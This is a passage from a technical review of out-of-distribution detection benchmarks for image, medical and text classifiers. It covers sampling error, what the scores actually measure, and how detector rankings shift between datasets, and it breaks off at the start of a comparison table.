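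Fi-ImageNet-1k contains images that people mistakenly accepted as examples of an ID class when ImageNet was built, so each image tends to resemble that class. Unlike ImageNet-O's selection, this one does not target a single network, and the set was the hardest for all eight supervised networks. But these outliers are the ones most likely to fool a person, so the 65% figure does not estimate how often a detector would accept new objects in ordinary use.

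A more serious objection is that the training images were collected in a similar way, so they may also include tayras labelled as weasels. A network that accepted a tayra after learning from such images would be doing what it was trained to do. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* mentions a cross-validation test in which model predictions agreed with about 90% of the training labels, but the test does not show how many of the remaining images are of objects outside the 1,000 classes. Searching the training set for the 522 classes, and retraining without any images of them, would show how much of the error comes from mislabelled training images like these.

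### Sampling error with 655 images

A rate measured on few images is imprecise. If the images are independent draws from a larger population, the standard error of a false positive rate p on n images is:

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 655) ≈ 0.0186

The 95% margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points (1.96 standard errors), so the 65.0% for EVA02-L could plausibly be from 61.3% to 68.7%. That margin is far too small to explain the difference from NINCO or ImageNet-OOD.

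As a check, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the 14 older sets. The average FPR@95 across samples was always within 0.13 points of the rate on the full set. The order of the 21 scores was also mostly stable, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.95, but the order of the top few was less reliable.

A large number of images can also make a test set seem more precise than it is. By the same formula, an error rate measured on NINCO's 5,879 images has a standard error of only 0.5 points, but the images come from just 64 classes, and detectors tend to succeed or fail on whole classes. If the error rates of the 64 classes had a standard deviation of 25 points, their average would have a standard error of 25/√64, or about 3.1 points, as an estimate for other classes of the same kind. Fi-ImageNet-1k has far fewer images but 522 classes, so it may be at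 least as precise for this purpose.

Sampling error matters most when comparing detectors. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best score led the second best by 2.8 points with DINOv3-7B and by 2.1 points with the ResNet-50. With the other six networks, the lead was 0 to 1.5 points. If the two DINOv3-7B results came from separate samples of 655 images, the margin of error for their difference would be about 5.1 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

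In fact both scores were tested on the same images, so a paired test would be sharper. It ignores the images on which the two detectors agree. Let b be the number that only the better detector accepts as ID, and c the number that only the other accepts. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if:

(c − b) / √(b + c) > 1.96

A lead of 2.8 points, or about 18 images, would be significant if the detectors disagreed on fewer than about 85 of the 655 images. For the ResNet-50's lead of about 14 images, the limit is around 50 disagreements. Readers cannot run this test because the published rates do not include the number of disagreements. Even a significant result would need some caution, because the winner was the best of 21 scores on the same test set.

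## Do the benchmarks measure the detection of new classes?

A clean outlier set guarantees that its images show new classes. It does not guarantee that a detector flags them for that reason, because a score can also drop when a photograph has an unusual style or when the classifier hesitates between two known classes. Researchers use the same scores for three different aims:

- New-class detection means flagging images that belong to none of the training classes. OpenOOD and the cleaned outlier sets use this definition.
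- Failure detection means flagging images that the classifier labels wrongly, for whatever reason.
- Shift detection means flagging any image that differs from the training data, including one with unfamiliar blur, lighting or style.

Suppose a classifier that learned to recognise zebras from photographs receives a pencil sketch of one. A new-class detector should accept the sketch, because zebras are a known class. A shift detector should flag it, because the training data had no sketches. A failure detector should flag it only if the classifier misclassifies it.

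| Image | New-class detection | Failure detection | Shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a zebra, labelled correctly | accept | accept | accept |
| Photograph of a zebra, labelled wrongly | accept | flag | accept |
| Sketch of a zebra, labelled correctly | accept | accept | flag |
| Sketch of a zebra, labelled wrongly | accept | flag | flag |
| Photograph of an unknown animal | flag | flag | flag |

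Shift detection also requires deciding how much change is too much. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, and no step was an obvious cutoff.

### Do newer scores respond to new classes or to unusual images?

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to contain new classes with little change in style, and compared it with sets that keep the ImageNet-1K classes but change the style. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, including cartoons, embroidery and origami. ImageNet-Sketch has sketches of all 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C has photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions.

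Their first experiment matched new classes and altered known classes for visual distance. They measured how far each image was from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They then divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouping images at similar distances, and calculated how well a ResNet-50 detector separated each subset from ImageNet-1K. For each dataset, they fitted a line:

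AUROC = α + β × distance

With the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R but only 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The two intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct but overlapped for the MSP. At similar distances, the newer scores therefore flagged renditions of known classes more readily than photographs of new ones. This conclusion assumes that the distance is a fair measure, but a network trained on photographs may underestimate how unusual a cartoon is.

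A photograph of an ostrich illustrates the effect. The ResNet-50 recognised it with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the bird. The classifier was still 98% confident, and MSP still ranked the image above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Although the class and the prediction had not changed, energy now ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

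The third experiment used five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks have no training distribution, so Yang and colleagues argue that a sound score should be unable to separate any two sets of images, giving an AUROC of about 50%. With the seven scores they tested, the AUROC was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but blurred images tended to score as OOD, and noisy images and ImageNet-R tended to score as more ID-like than ordinary photographs.

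The test on untrained networks shows that the scores can reflect image statistics without learned knowledge of objects, much as the simple smoothness test did on badly resized images. It does not explain the results of the first experiment, because ImageNet-R scored as more ID-like with untrained networks but less ID-like with the trained network.

### How much better than the MSP are newer scores on new classes?

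Yang and colleagues also tested nine scores, including the MSP, on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs. In the first two columns of results, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet-1K images. In the third, they are sketches of known classes, and the OOD images come from ImageNet-OOD. The last column covers failure detection on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD combined, where every new-class image counts as a failure.

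| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against new classes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 36.9% | 65.7% |
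| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

ASH beat the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but no score beat the MSP by even one point on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the scores disagreed most and found that ViM tended to reject texture-like images, while ASH tended to reject images containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more images of these kinds, which would explain the larger gains there. But the two sets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD has no animals, so the difference in style is probably only part of the reason.

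All the values in the sketch column are below 50%, so every score usually rated a photograph of a new class as more ID-like than a sketch of a known one. The MSP came closest to chance, and the newer scores did worse.

ReAct's results should be read with some caution. On a ResNet-50 in OpenOOD, it beat the MSP by more than eight points on the far-OOD sets, which include OpenImage-O. Yang and colleagues took ReAct's settings from the original ablation studies and applied them to 13 networks, and these settings may not have suited some of the networks.

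Even the small gain from the maximum logit has an unexpected source. The AUROC can be divided into a part for correctly classified ID images and a part for misclassified ones, where a is the classifier's accuracy:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct ID) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified ID)

| Score | Correct ID against new classes | Misclassified ID against new classes | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
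| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Maximum logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

For a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 76.2%, the formula gives 79.2% for the MSP and 80.5% for the maximum logit. The maximum logit is slightly worse on correctly classified images, so its whole advantage comes from giving misclassified images higher scores.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the detector is for. A misclassified photograph of a known class still shows a known class, so a detector of new classes should accept it, while a detector of classification errors should reject it. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper was ambiguous about whether the in-distribution test images include misclassified ones, and in this comparison, which score performs better depends on whether they are included.

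The threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD also rejects correctly classified images of known classes. With the MSP, it rejected 18.0% of these images in ImageNet-1K, 41.9% in ImageNet-R and 53.6% in ImageNet-C. With ViM, it rejected 22.2%, 68.8% and 85.3%. Switching from the MSP to ViM would therefore lose many more correct answers on altered images, with no gain on new classes.

### Altered images as ID: the full-spectrum test

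OpenOOD v1.5 includes a version of its ImageNet tests, which Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, that penalises detectors for flagging altered images of known classes. They leave the outlier sets unchanged and add three sets of images to the in-distribution data: 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same 1,000 classes.

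On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points. For the MSP on a ResNet-50, it fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and the far-OOD AUROC fell from 85.23% to 72.32%.

These figures also allow an estimate for the altered images alone. There are 45,000 ordinary ID images and about 50,000 altered ones, and the AUROC is an average over all of them:

60.79% ≈ 0.474 × 76.02% + 0.526 × A, so A ≈ 47%

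The MSP therefore did slightly worse than chance at separating altered known classes from near-OOD images. This agrees with the sketch test and with the 48.0% Yang and colleagues found for ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for counting altered images as ID: people would still recognise the known class, and flagging such images wastes the classifier's ability to handle them. The second reason applies only when the classifier is right. Its accuracy on the combined ID images was 54.35%, which by the same calculation implies about 35% on the altered ones. It therefore mislabelled roughly two thirds of the altered images, which the detector is supposed to accept in the full-spectrum test, and someone who wanted to catch errors would prefer to have those mislabelled images flagged.

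The ranking of methods also changed. MOS, a training method that first sorts classes into broader groups, fell only from 72.85% to 66.17%, moving from about three points behind the MSP in the standard test to more than five ahead in the full-spectrum test. The best combination reached 69.66%, still well below the MSP's result in the standard test. It paired AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with stored training features.

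### Can OOD detectors catch the classifier's errors?

Many papers on OOD detection say that their purpose is to prevent silent errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that such papers should then test whether detectors find errors. They recommend a metric called AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. To calculate it, rank the n test images by score, find the error rate among the k highest-scoring images for every k, and average the results:

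AURC = (1/n) Σₖ (errors among the top k) / k

Suppose a detector ranks four images and only the third is misclassified. The error rates among the top one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average, the AURC, is 0.146. If the misclassified image were ranked last, the AURC would be 0.063, and with no errors at all it would be zero. The AURC therefore improves with both a better ranking and a more accurate classifier.

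This matters when a method changes the classifier as well as the score. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the true class, ranked errors on CIFAR-100 better than a softmax score averaged over 50 random variants of the network. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged score had a lower (better) AURC than ConfidNet, 0.067 against 0.073.

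Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on six ID datasets, including wildlife-camera photographs and microscope images of tissue. The table shows part of their results, for a ViT with CIFAR-100 as ID. The values are AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. In the new-class rows, they left out misclassified ID images so that the results would reflect only the new classes.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
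|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unseen kinds of known categories | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes from SVHN | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The MSP was better whenever the images showed known categories. The scores designed for OOD detection did slightly better, but only on new classes. Across the whole study, the MSP or its averaged variant was best or close to best on every kind of test except new classes. The comparison did not include ReAct, ViM or the energy score, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

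Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding error can make the MSP look worse than it is. When a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic rounds many softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so the MSP can no longer rank those images. For a ViT on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% for separating correct from incorrect predictions. Papers that compare new scores with a 32-bit MSP on a ViT may therefore have overstated the improvement.

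Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used the known labels to simulate a detector that flagged every OOD image and accepted every ID image. In most of their 18 tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because it accepted the misclassified ID images. It missed more errors in the tests with altered images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

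The 7% figure depends on how common new classes are in the test. If they make up a share π of all inputs, and the classifier mislabels a share e of the ID images, a perfect new-class detector catches this share of all errors:

π / [π + (1 − π)e]

If the classifier mislabels 5% of ID images (e = 5%) and the test set has equal numbers of ID and OOD images, new classes account for 95% of its errors. If only one input in a hundred belongs to a new class, that share drops to 17%. A hospital that rarely sees an unknown disease would therefore catch few of its classifier's errors by detecting new classes, however high the detector's AUROC.

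Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors over 54 combinations of dataset and network, and the results differed between the two aims. Adding ReAct to the MSP or the energy score helped most clearly when the aim was to catch errors. Yang and colleagues overstate the study's findings when they cite it among those that found no modern detector better than the MSP at failure detection.

### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

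In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that logit-based scores measure only whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure only whether the image produces unusual features. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the score can make it do so.

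They argue that a classifier only has to learn features that separate its training classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The training didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the features of the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing.

Li and colleagues tested how well the features of larger networks separate ID from OOD examples by training a linear classifier on both and measuring its error on held-out examples. They treat this error as a lower limit on the error of any feature-based score. On ImageNet-OOD, it was above 5% even for the largest network they tried, a ViT-G/14 trained with the self-supervised method DINOv2. The limit isn't strict, because a nonlinear score might use patterns that a linear classifier misses.

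A second problem is knowing which features to use. For four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions required the OOD images, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

Li and colleagues tested logit-based scores on ImageNet photographs that show several known classes, which make the classifier unsure. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Li and colleagues also found that networks were as confident about the "striped" category of Textures as about ID images, but this is weak evidence because the category contains many zebras.

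Their language experiment confuses detecting new classes with detecting shift. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so a new-class detector should accept its examples. Only a shift detector should flag them.

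### Why scale and outlier exposure are not a cure

Li and colleagues examined the usual remedies and found that larger networks with more pretraining did better but still made many mistakes. On ImageNet-OOD, replacing a ResNet-50 with the ViT-G/14 lowered the FPR@95 from 77.4% to 56.2% for the MSP and from 80.4% to 44.8% for the maximum logit. They accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

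Outlier Exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most outlier sets, but not of MNIST's handwritten digits. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that were altered or came from a different source. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images seems to make it worse at recognising known classes when their images differ from those it was trained on.

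Adding an "other" class had a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the porcupines.

Another remedy is to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, for example by training several networks and comparing their predictions. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while the number of unknown classes in the world stays the same. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made this kind of detector worse.

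Using a generative model to estimate the probability density p(x) of the ID images does not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and the model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. By direct calculation, scoring each point by its true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while treating larger values as more likely to be OOD gives 92.1%. The second score is higher because it uses the knowledge that OOD values tend to be larger.

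The same example is a problem for Li and colleagues' own proposal to develop methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Calculating that probability requires assuming something about the other distribution. If the OOD data lay to the left, the second rule would perform very badly and the density would do as well as before.

### Is an imperfect proxy good enough?

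One reply to Li and colleagues is that a score can be useful without directly measuring whether an input belongs to a new class, just as a smoke alarm is useful although it detects particles rather than fire. An AUROC of about 80% on ImageNet-OOD is far from chance, the MSP takes very little computation, and a classifier with 1,000 classes has to learn many more features than one with three. Their figures for the ViT-G/14 also suggest that large networks contain most of the information needed, even if current scores use it badly.

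How convincing this reply is depends on how much harm mistakes would cause. A detector that accepts 77% of new-class images at the usual threshold could help someone choose photographs for human review, but it would be a poor safeguard in a car. The reply also defends the scores more than the tests. Guérin and colleagues point out that failure detection does not need a stand-in test, because anyone with labelled images can count how many errors a detector catches.

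Another reply is that some users want every shift flagged, so sensitivity to blur or style is not always a fault. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes three monitors, applied in sequence, for a vision system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range the system was designed for. The second checks whether the image resembles the training data, using only its brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. The third looks for signs of error inside the network. Fog should set off the second monitor even if the network still finds the runway, because nobody has verified the network's performance in such conditions.

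Dario and colleagues would not use the standard scores for the second monitor. They classify the MSP, the energy score, ReAct, the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours as error monitors, because a low score could come from an unusual image or from the network misclassifying an ordinary one. They count a method as OOD detection only if it examines the input without using the monitored network, which excludes most of the methods in OpenOOD.

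The terms are still unsettled even within this one application. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) treats OOD detection as a check of the network's outputs for atypical or inconsistent predictions. It proposes a separate check of whether the network's internal features include the ones its prediction is known to rely on. An image could pass every test of its pixels and produce a confident output, yet fail this separate check.

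## Does a ranking on one dataset hold on another?

Tajwar and colleagues trained every network the same way and compared four methods (the MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and POD) on the 16 pairs of ID and outlier sets they had used to show the effect of tuning. Even without tuning, no method beat any other on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training data, but on only three with a tenth of it.

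The full-data results are more orderly than this suggests. The Mahalanobis distance beat the MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, and both exceptions had CIFAR-100 as ID and photographs of ordinary objects, from CIFAR-10 or STL-10, as outliers. With SVHN's house numbers as ID, the MSP came last on all six outlier sets. The 16 pairs involve only three ID datasets, so they are far from independent tests.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis distance's collapse with less data to the covariance matrix C, which is hard to estimate from few images. For a feature vector of 512 numbers, the usual length in their ResNet-34, C has 131,328 separate entries. POD doesn't need this matrix. It beat the Mahalanobis distance on four dataset pairs with the full data and on ten with a tenth of the data, which supports their explanation. However, the networks also became much worse at classification with less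 data, and their accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 37%.

### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues built two small datasets of points in a plane, each with two ID classes, to show that such reversals are not caused by implementation details. One detector uses the MSP of a linear classifier, and the other uses the distance to the nearest training point. Both approaches classify the ID test points perfectly.

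In the first dataset, the ID classes are clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers lie around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary runs between the two clusters, near (−6, −6), and its confidence rises with distance from that boundary. The ID clusters are about 5.7 units from the boundary and the outliers about 17.7, so every outlier gets a higher MSP than every ID point, and the MSP's AUROC is 0%. The outliers are about 12 units from the nearest cluster, so the distance score's AUROC is 100%.

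In the second dataset, one class consists of nine points on a ring around (−5, −5) and six stragglers around (−0.8, −0.8). The other class is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). The outliers lie around (0, 0), between the classes and close to the boundary, and the MSP reaches 100%. But the outliers are about 1.1 units from the stragglers. Neighbouring points on the rings are 1.0 to 1.7 units apart, and half of the ID points are in the test set, so many ID test points are farther from a training point than the outliers are. The distance score therefore gets 32.5%.

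In general, rankings can change from one outlier set to another because AUROC is an average over the outliers in the set. For each outlier, the quantity averaged is the share of ID images that score higher than it. Suppose score A places sketches low among the ID images and textures high, and score B does the opposite. A then has the higher AUROC on a set of sketches, and B on a set of textures. A score can rank first on every outlier set only if it places every possible outlier at least as low among the ID images as each of its rivals does.

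The second toy dataset is weaker evidence about distance scores in general, because only some distance rules fail on it. Averaging the distance to all training points of the nearest class, as POD does, raises the AUROC from 32.5% to 100%, while averaging over both classes lowers it to 0%. Neither kind of toy example shows how often real data will cause a reversal.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K

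Zhang and colleagues found "no single winner" in OpenOOD v1.5 either. ReAct and ASH did very well on ImageNet but less well on CIFAR, while nearest neighbours did well on CIFAR but had no clear advantage on larger datasets. They attribute this partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. That may explain how different scores came to suit different datasets, but not why rankings reverse within a single table where every score follows the same protocol.

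They do not calculate how closely the rankings agree. The calculation here, which is not theirs, uses the 19 post-hoc methods with near-OOD results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. It ranks the methods on each dataset, takes the difference d between each method's two ranks, and applies Spearman's formula for n methods:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. The table shows ten of the methods.

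| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC (rank) | ImageNet-1K AUROC (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% (1) | 71.1% (15) | 196 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% (2) | 77.0% (4) | 4 |
| ViM | 88.7% (3) | 72.1% (14) | 121 |
| MSP | 88.0% (5) | 76.0% (7) | 4 |
| Energy score | 87.6% (7) | 75.9% (8) | 1 |
| ReAct | 87.1% (9) | 77.4% (2) | 49 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 84.2% (10) | 55.4% (17) | 49 |
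| ASH | 75.3% (16) | 78.2% (1) | 225 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4% (17) | 49.7% (19) | 4 |
| Gram | 58.7% (18) | 61.7% (16) | 4 |

The other nine methods add 167, for a total of 824:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 824 / (19 × 360) ≈ 0.28

With 19 methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, so the correlation of 0.28 is compatible with no relationship. Most of it comes from two methods, Gram and multi-layer Mahalanobis, which did badly on both datasets. Without them, the correlation is 0.05.

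Ranks can exaggerate small differences. On CIFAR-10, the methods in fourth to ninth place are within one point of each other. But the largest changes in rank reflect large differences in score. Nearest neighbours went from 2.6 points above the MSP to 4.9 below it, and ASH went from 12.8 points below it to 2.2 above.

The networks also differ, since OpenOOD uses a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-200 allows a closer comparison with CIFAR-10 because its classifier is also a ResNet-18, and the correlation between the two is 0.53. The correlation is 0.83 between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, which have the same outlier sets and overlapping classes. A good result on ImageNet-200 is therefore a useful guide to performance on ImageNet-1K, unlike a good result on CIFAR-10.

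### How an average picks the winner

Averaging over several outlier sets gives a single ranking, but the ranking depends on which sets go into the average. On ImageNet-1K, ViM is 3.94 points behind the MSP on near-OOD and 7.45 points ahead on far-OOD. If the far-OOD average has weight w, ViM wins when:

7.45w > 3.94(1 − w), or w > 0.35

OpenOOD reports the near-OOD and far-OOD averages separately. Averaging its two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets with equal weights would give far-OOD a weight of 0.6, and ViM would beat the MSP by 84.4% to 81.5%. On the near-OOD sets alone, the MSP would win. An author can therefore change which method ranks first by summarizing the same measurements differently.

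The ranking can also depend on whether one counts wins or averages scores. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 as training data, ODIN beat the Mahalanobis distance on three of Tajwar and colleagues' five outlier sets, but the Mahalanobis distance had the higher average (78.2% against 74.4%) because it scored 34 points higher on SVHN.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100 as ID. SuperCIFAR-100 groups CIFAR-100's images into 20 broad classes. The study sorts outlier sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's features. It then uses rank tests to find the leading scores that are statistically tied, rather than a single winner.

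On a convolutional network, the energy score and the maximum logit most often led on near outliers. On far outliers, the leaders included CTM, which compares features with class averages, and fDBD, which uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. Whether a dataset counts as near, mid or far depends on the in-distribution data. SVHN, for example, is mid for the CIFAR datasets but far for TinyImageNet. Merging the mid and far groups can hide differences. In one case with CIFAR-100, the merged group had eight tied winners, while the separate groups had one and two, and no method won in both.

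The study also found that a Mahalanobis distance on feature vectors scaled to length one rarely reached the leading group on the four small datasets, but on ImageNet it was the best score more often than any other, in 34% of the comparisons. One weakness of the study is that its outlier sets include a resized version of LSUN, and the widely used resized copy of LSUN contains artificial noise. Such artefacts may partly explain why some scores lead on less similar outliers.

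### Vision-language models on ImageNet-X

Noda and colleagues also ran the nine CLIP-based methods from their ImageNet-X experiment on several other tests. ImageNet-FS-X adds altered images to both the ID and OOD halves of ImageNet-X. iWildCam consists of photographs from wildlife cameras, with some species as ID and others as OOD.

The table shows two of the methods. NegLabel uses a fixed list of negative names, while NegPrompt learns its negative descriptions from a few ID images. Noda and colleagues report the correlation of 0.90, and the other correlations were calculated from their AUROCs using the same formula.

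| Test | NegLabel's rank | NegPrompt's rank | Rank correlation with ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| SSB-hard, NINCO | 3 | 2 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet-X | 8 | 1 | |
| ImageNet-FS-X | 7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| iWildCam | 1 | 9 | −0.43 |

With only nine methods, a correlation must reach about 0.70 to be significant, so only the 0.90 correlation is. Noda and colleagues conclude that rankings stay stable when the style of the images changes, as long as the new classes remain equally similar to the known ones, but a single comparison is weak evidence for this. The iWildCam result is harder to interpret because CLIP without extra training classified no more than 15% of the known animals correctly.

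### Do rankings from natural images carry over to medicine?

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc methods on three medical tasks. The classifiers identified dividing cells in tissue images, instruments in gallbladder surgery, and signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The near-OOD sets included images of other cancers, other instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours.

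| Method | Average near-OOD AUROC, medical | Near-OOD AUROC, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 96.1% | 49.7% |
| ViM | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| ReAct | 58.7% | 77.4% |
| ASH | 57.6% | 78.2% |
| MSP | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Energy score | 48.8% | 75.9% |

The method that ranked last on ImageNet-1K ranked first on OpenMIBOOD's medical tasks. Across the 17 methods that OpenMIBOOD shares with the earlier calculation, the rank correlation between ImageNet-1K and OpenMIBOOD is −0.43. Choosing a detector for these medical tasks by its ImageNet rank would have been no better than choosing at random, and possibly worse.

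Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the winning method's results may be misleading. The method separated the ID tissue images almost perfectly from a set with a different cancer, species, scanner and laboratory, but did much worse when only the cancer differed. It uses early layers of the network, which respond to colours and edges, so it probably detected differences in scanner or staining. It may also have benefited from fitting its layer weights on validation outliers from the same datasets as the near-OOD test images. With this method excluded, the rank correlation is still −0.31.

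The brain scans also strongly influence the averages. On the tissue images, all the other methods scored between 51% and 66%, whereas on the brain scans the scores ranged from 26% to 99%. OpenMIBOOD also counts CT scans of the same patients as near-OOD, even though the diagnoses are unchanged, so it partly rewards methods for detecting a different imaging technique.

Scores based on the surgical classifier's output had an average AUROC of 34% on images of robotic instruments from another dataset, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This failure resembles the one on the first toy dataset. When the classifier labelled an ID image "grasper", its average confidence was 79%, but on the robotic instruments its average confidence in that label was 94%.

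### A more stable ranking on text

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, tested eight post-hoc methods on RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned to classify texts. One experiment used newsgroup posts about computers, politics and sports. They trained on the subtopics of one subject and used each of the other two as outliers, which gave six pairs.

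Apart from one tie, the eight methods ranked in the same order on all six pairs, from best to worst: ViM, nearest neighbours, energy, ReAct, GradNorm, MSP, KL-Matching and DICE. GradNorm uses the size of the classifier's gradients, KL-Matching compares the class probabilities with typical ones, and DICE removes some of the last layer's weights. With news headlines as ID and headlines on other topics as outliers, only ViM and nearest neighbours swapped places. On ImageNet-1K near-OOD, however, those two rank last among the eight.

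The order was less stable when the style or length of the text changed. Against restaurant and film reviews, which were much longer than the headlines, ViM fell below the MSP. A further experiment used reviews from different sources that all had the same two labels, positive and negative. The energy score no longer beat the MSP there, and GradNorm did worse than the MSP on all six pairs. All the methods used settings from their original papers, which mostly worked with images, so the poor results for DICE and KL-Matching may be partly due to unsuitable settings.

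Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, explain why the type of shift matters. They divide a text x into semantic features s, which depend on its label y, and background features b, such as style, which do not. If s and b are independent, the probability that a classifier estimates is:

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

An ideal classifier's confidence does not depend on the background, so it cannot respond to a change there. A language model that estimates the likelihood of the whole text responds to both kinds of feature. In the experiments, the MSP won on both pairs with new classes, and the language model won on 11 of the 12 pairs that differed mainly in background. The winner on a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of pair therefore depends on how many of each it includes. Only the two pairs with new classes test whether a method detects new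 classes, because the labels in the others stay essentially the same.

### What does carry over?

Across images, medicine and text, ViM beats the MSP on near-OOD data when the classifier has few classes and does worse than the MSP when it has many. The AUROCs in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, Gutbrod and colleagues, and Baran and colleagues.

| ID data | Classes | MSP | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
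| Brain scans | 2 | 53.5% | 98.4% |
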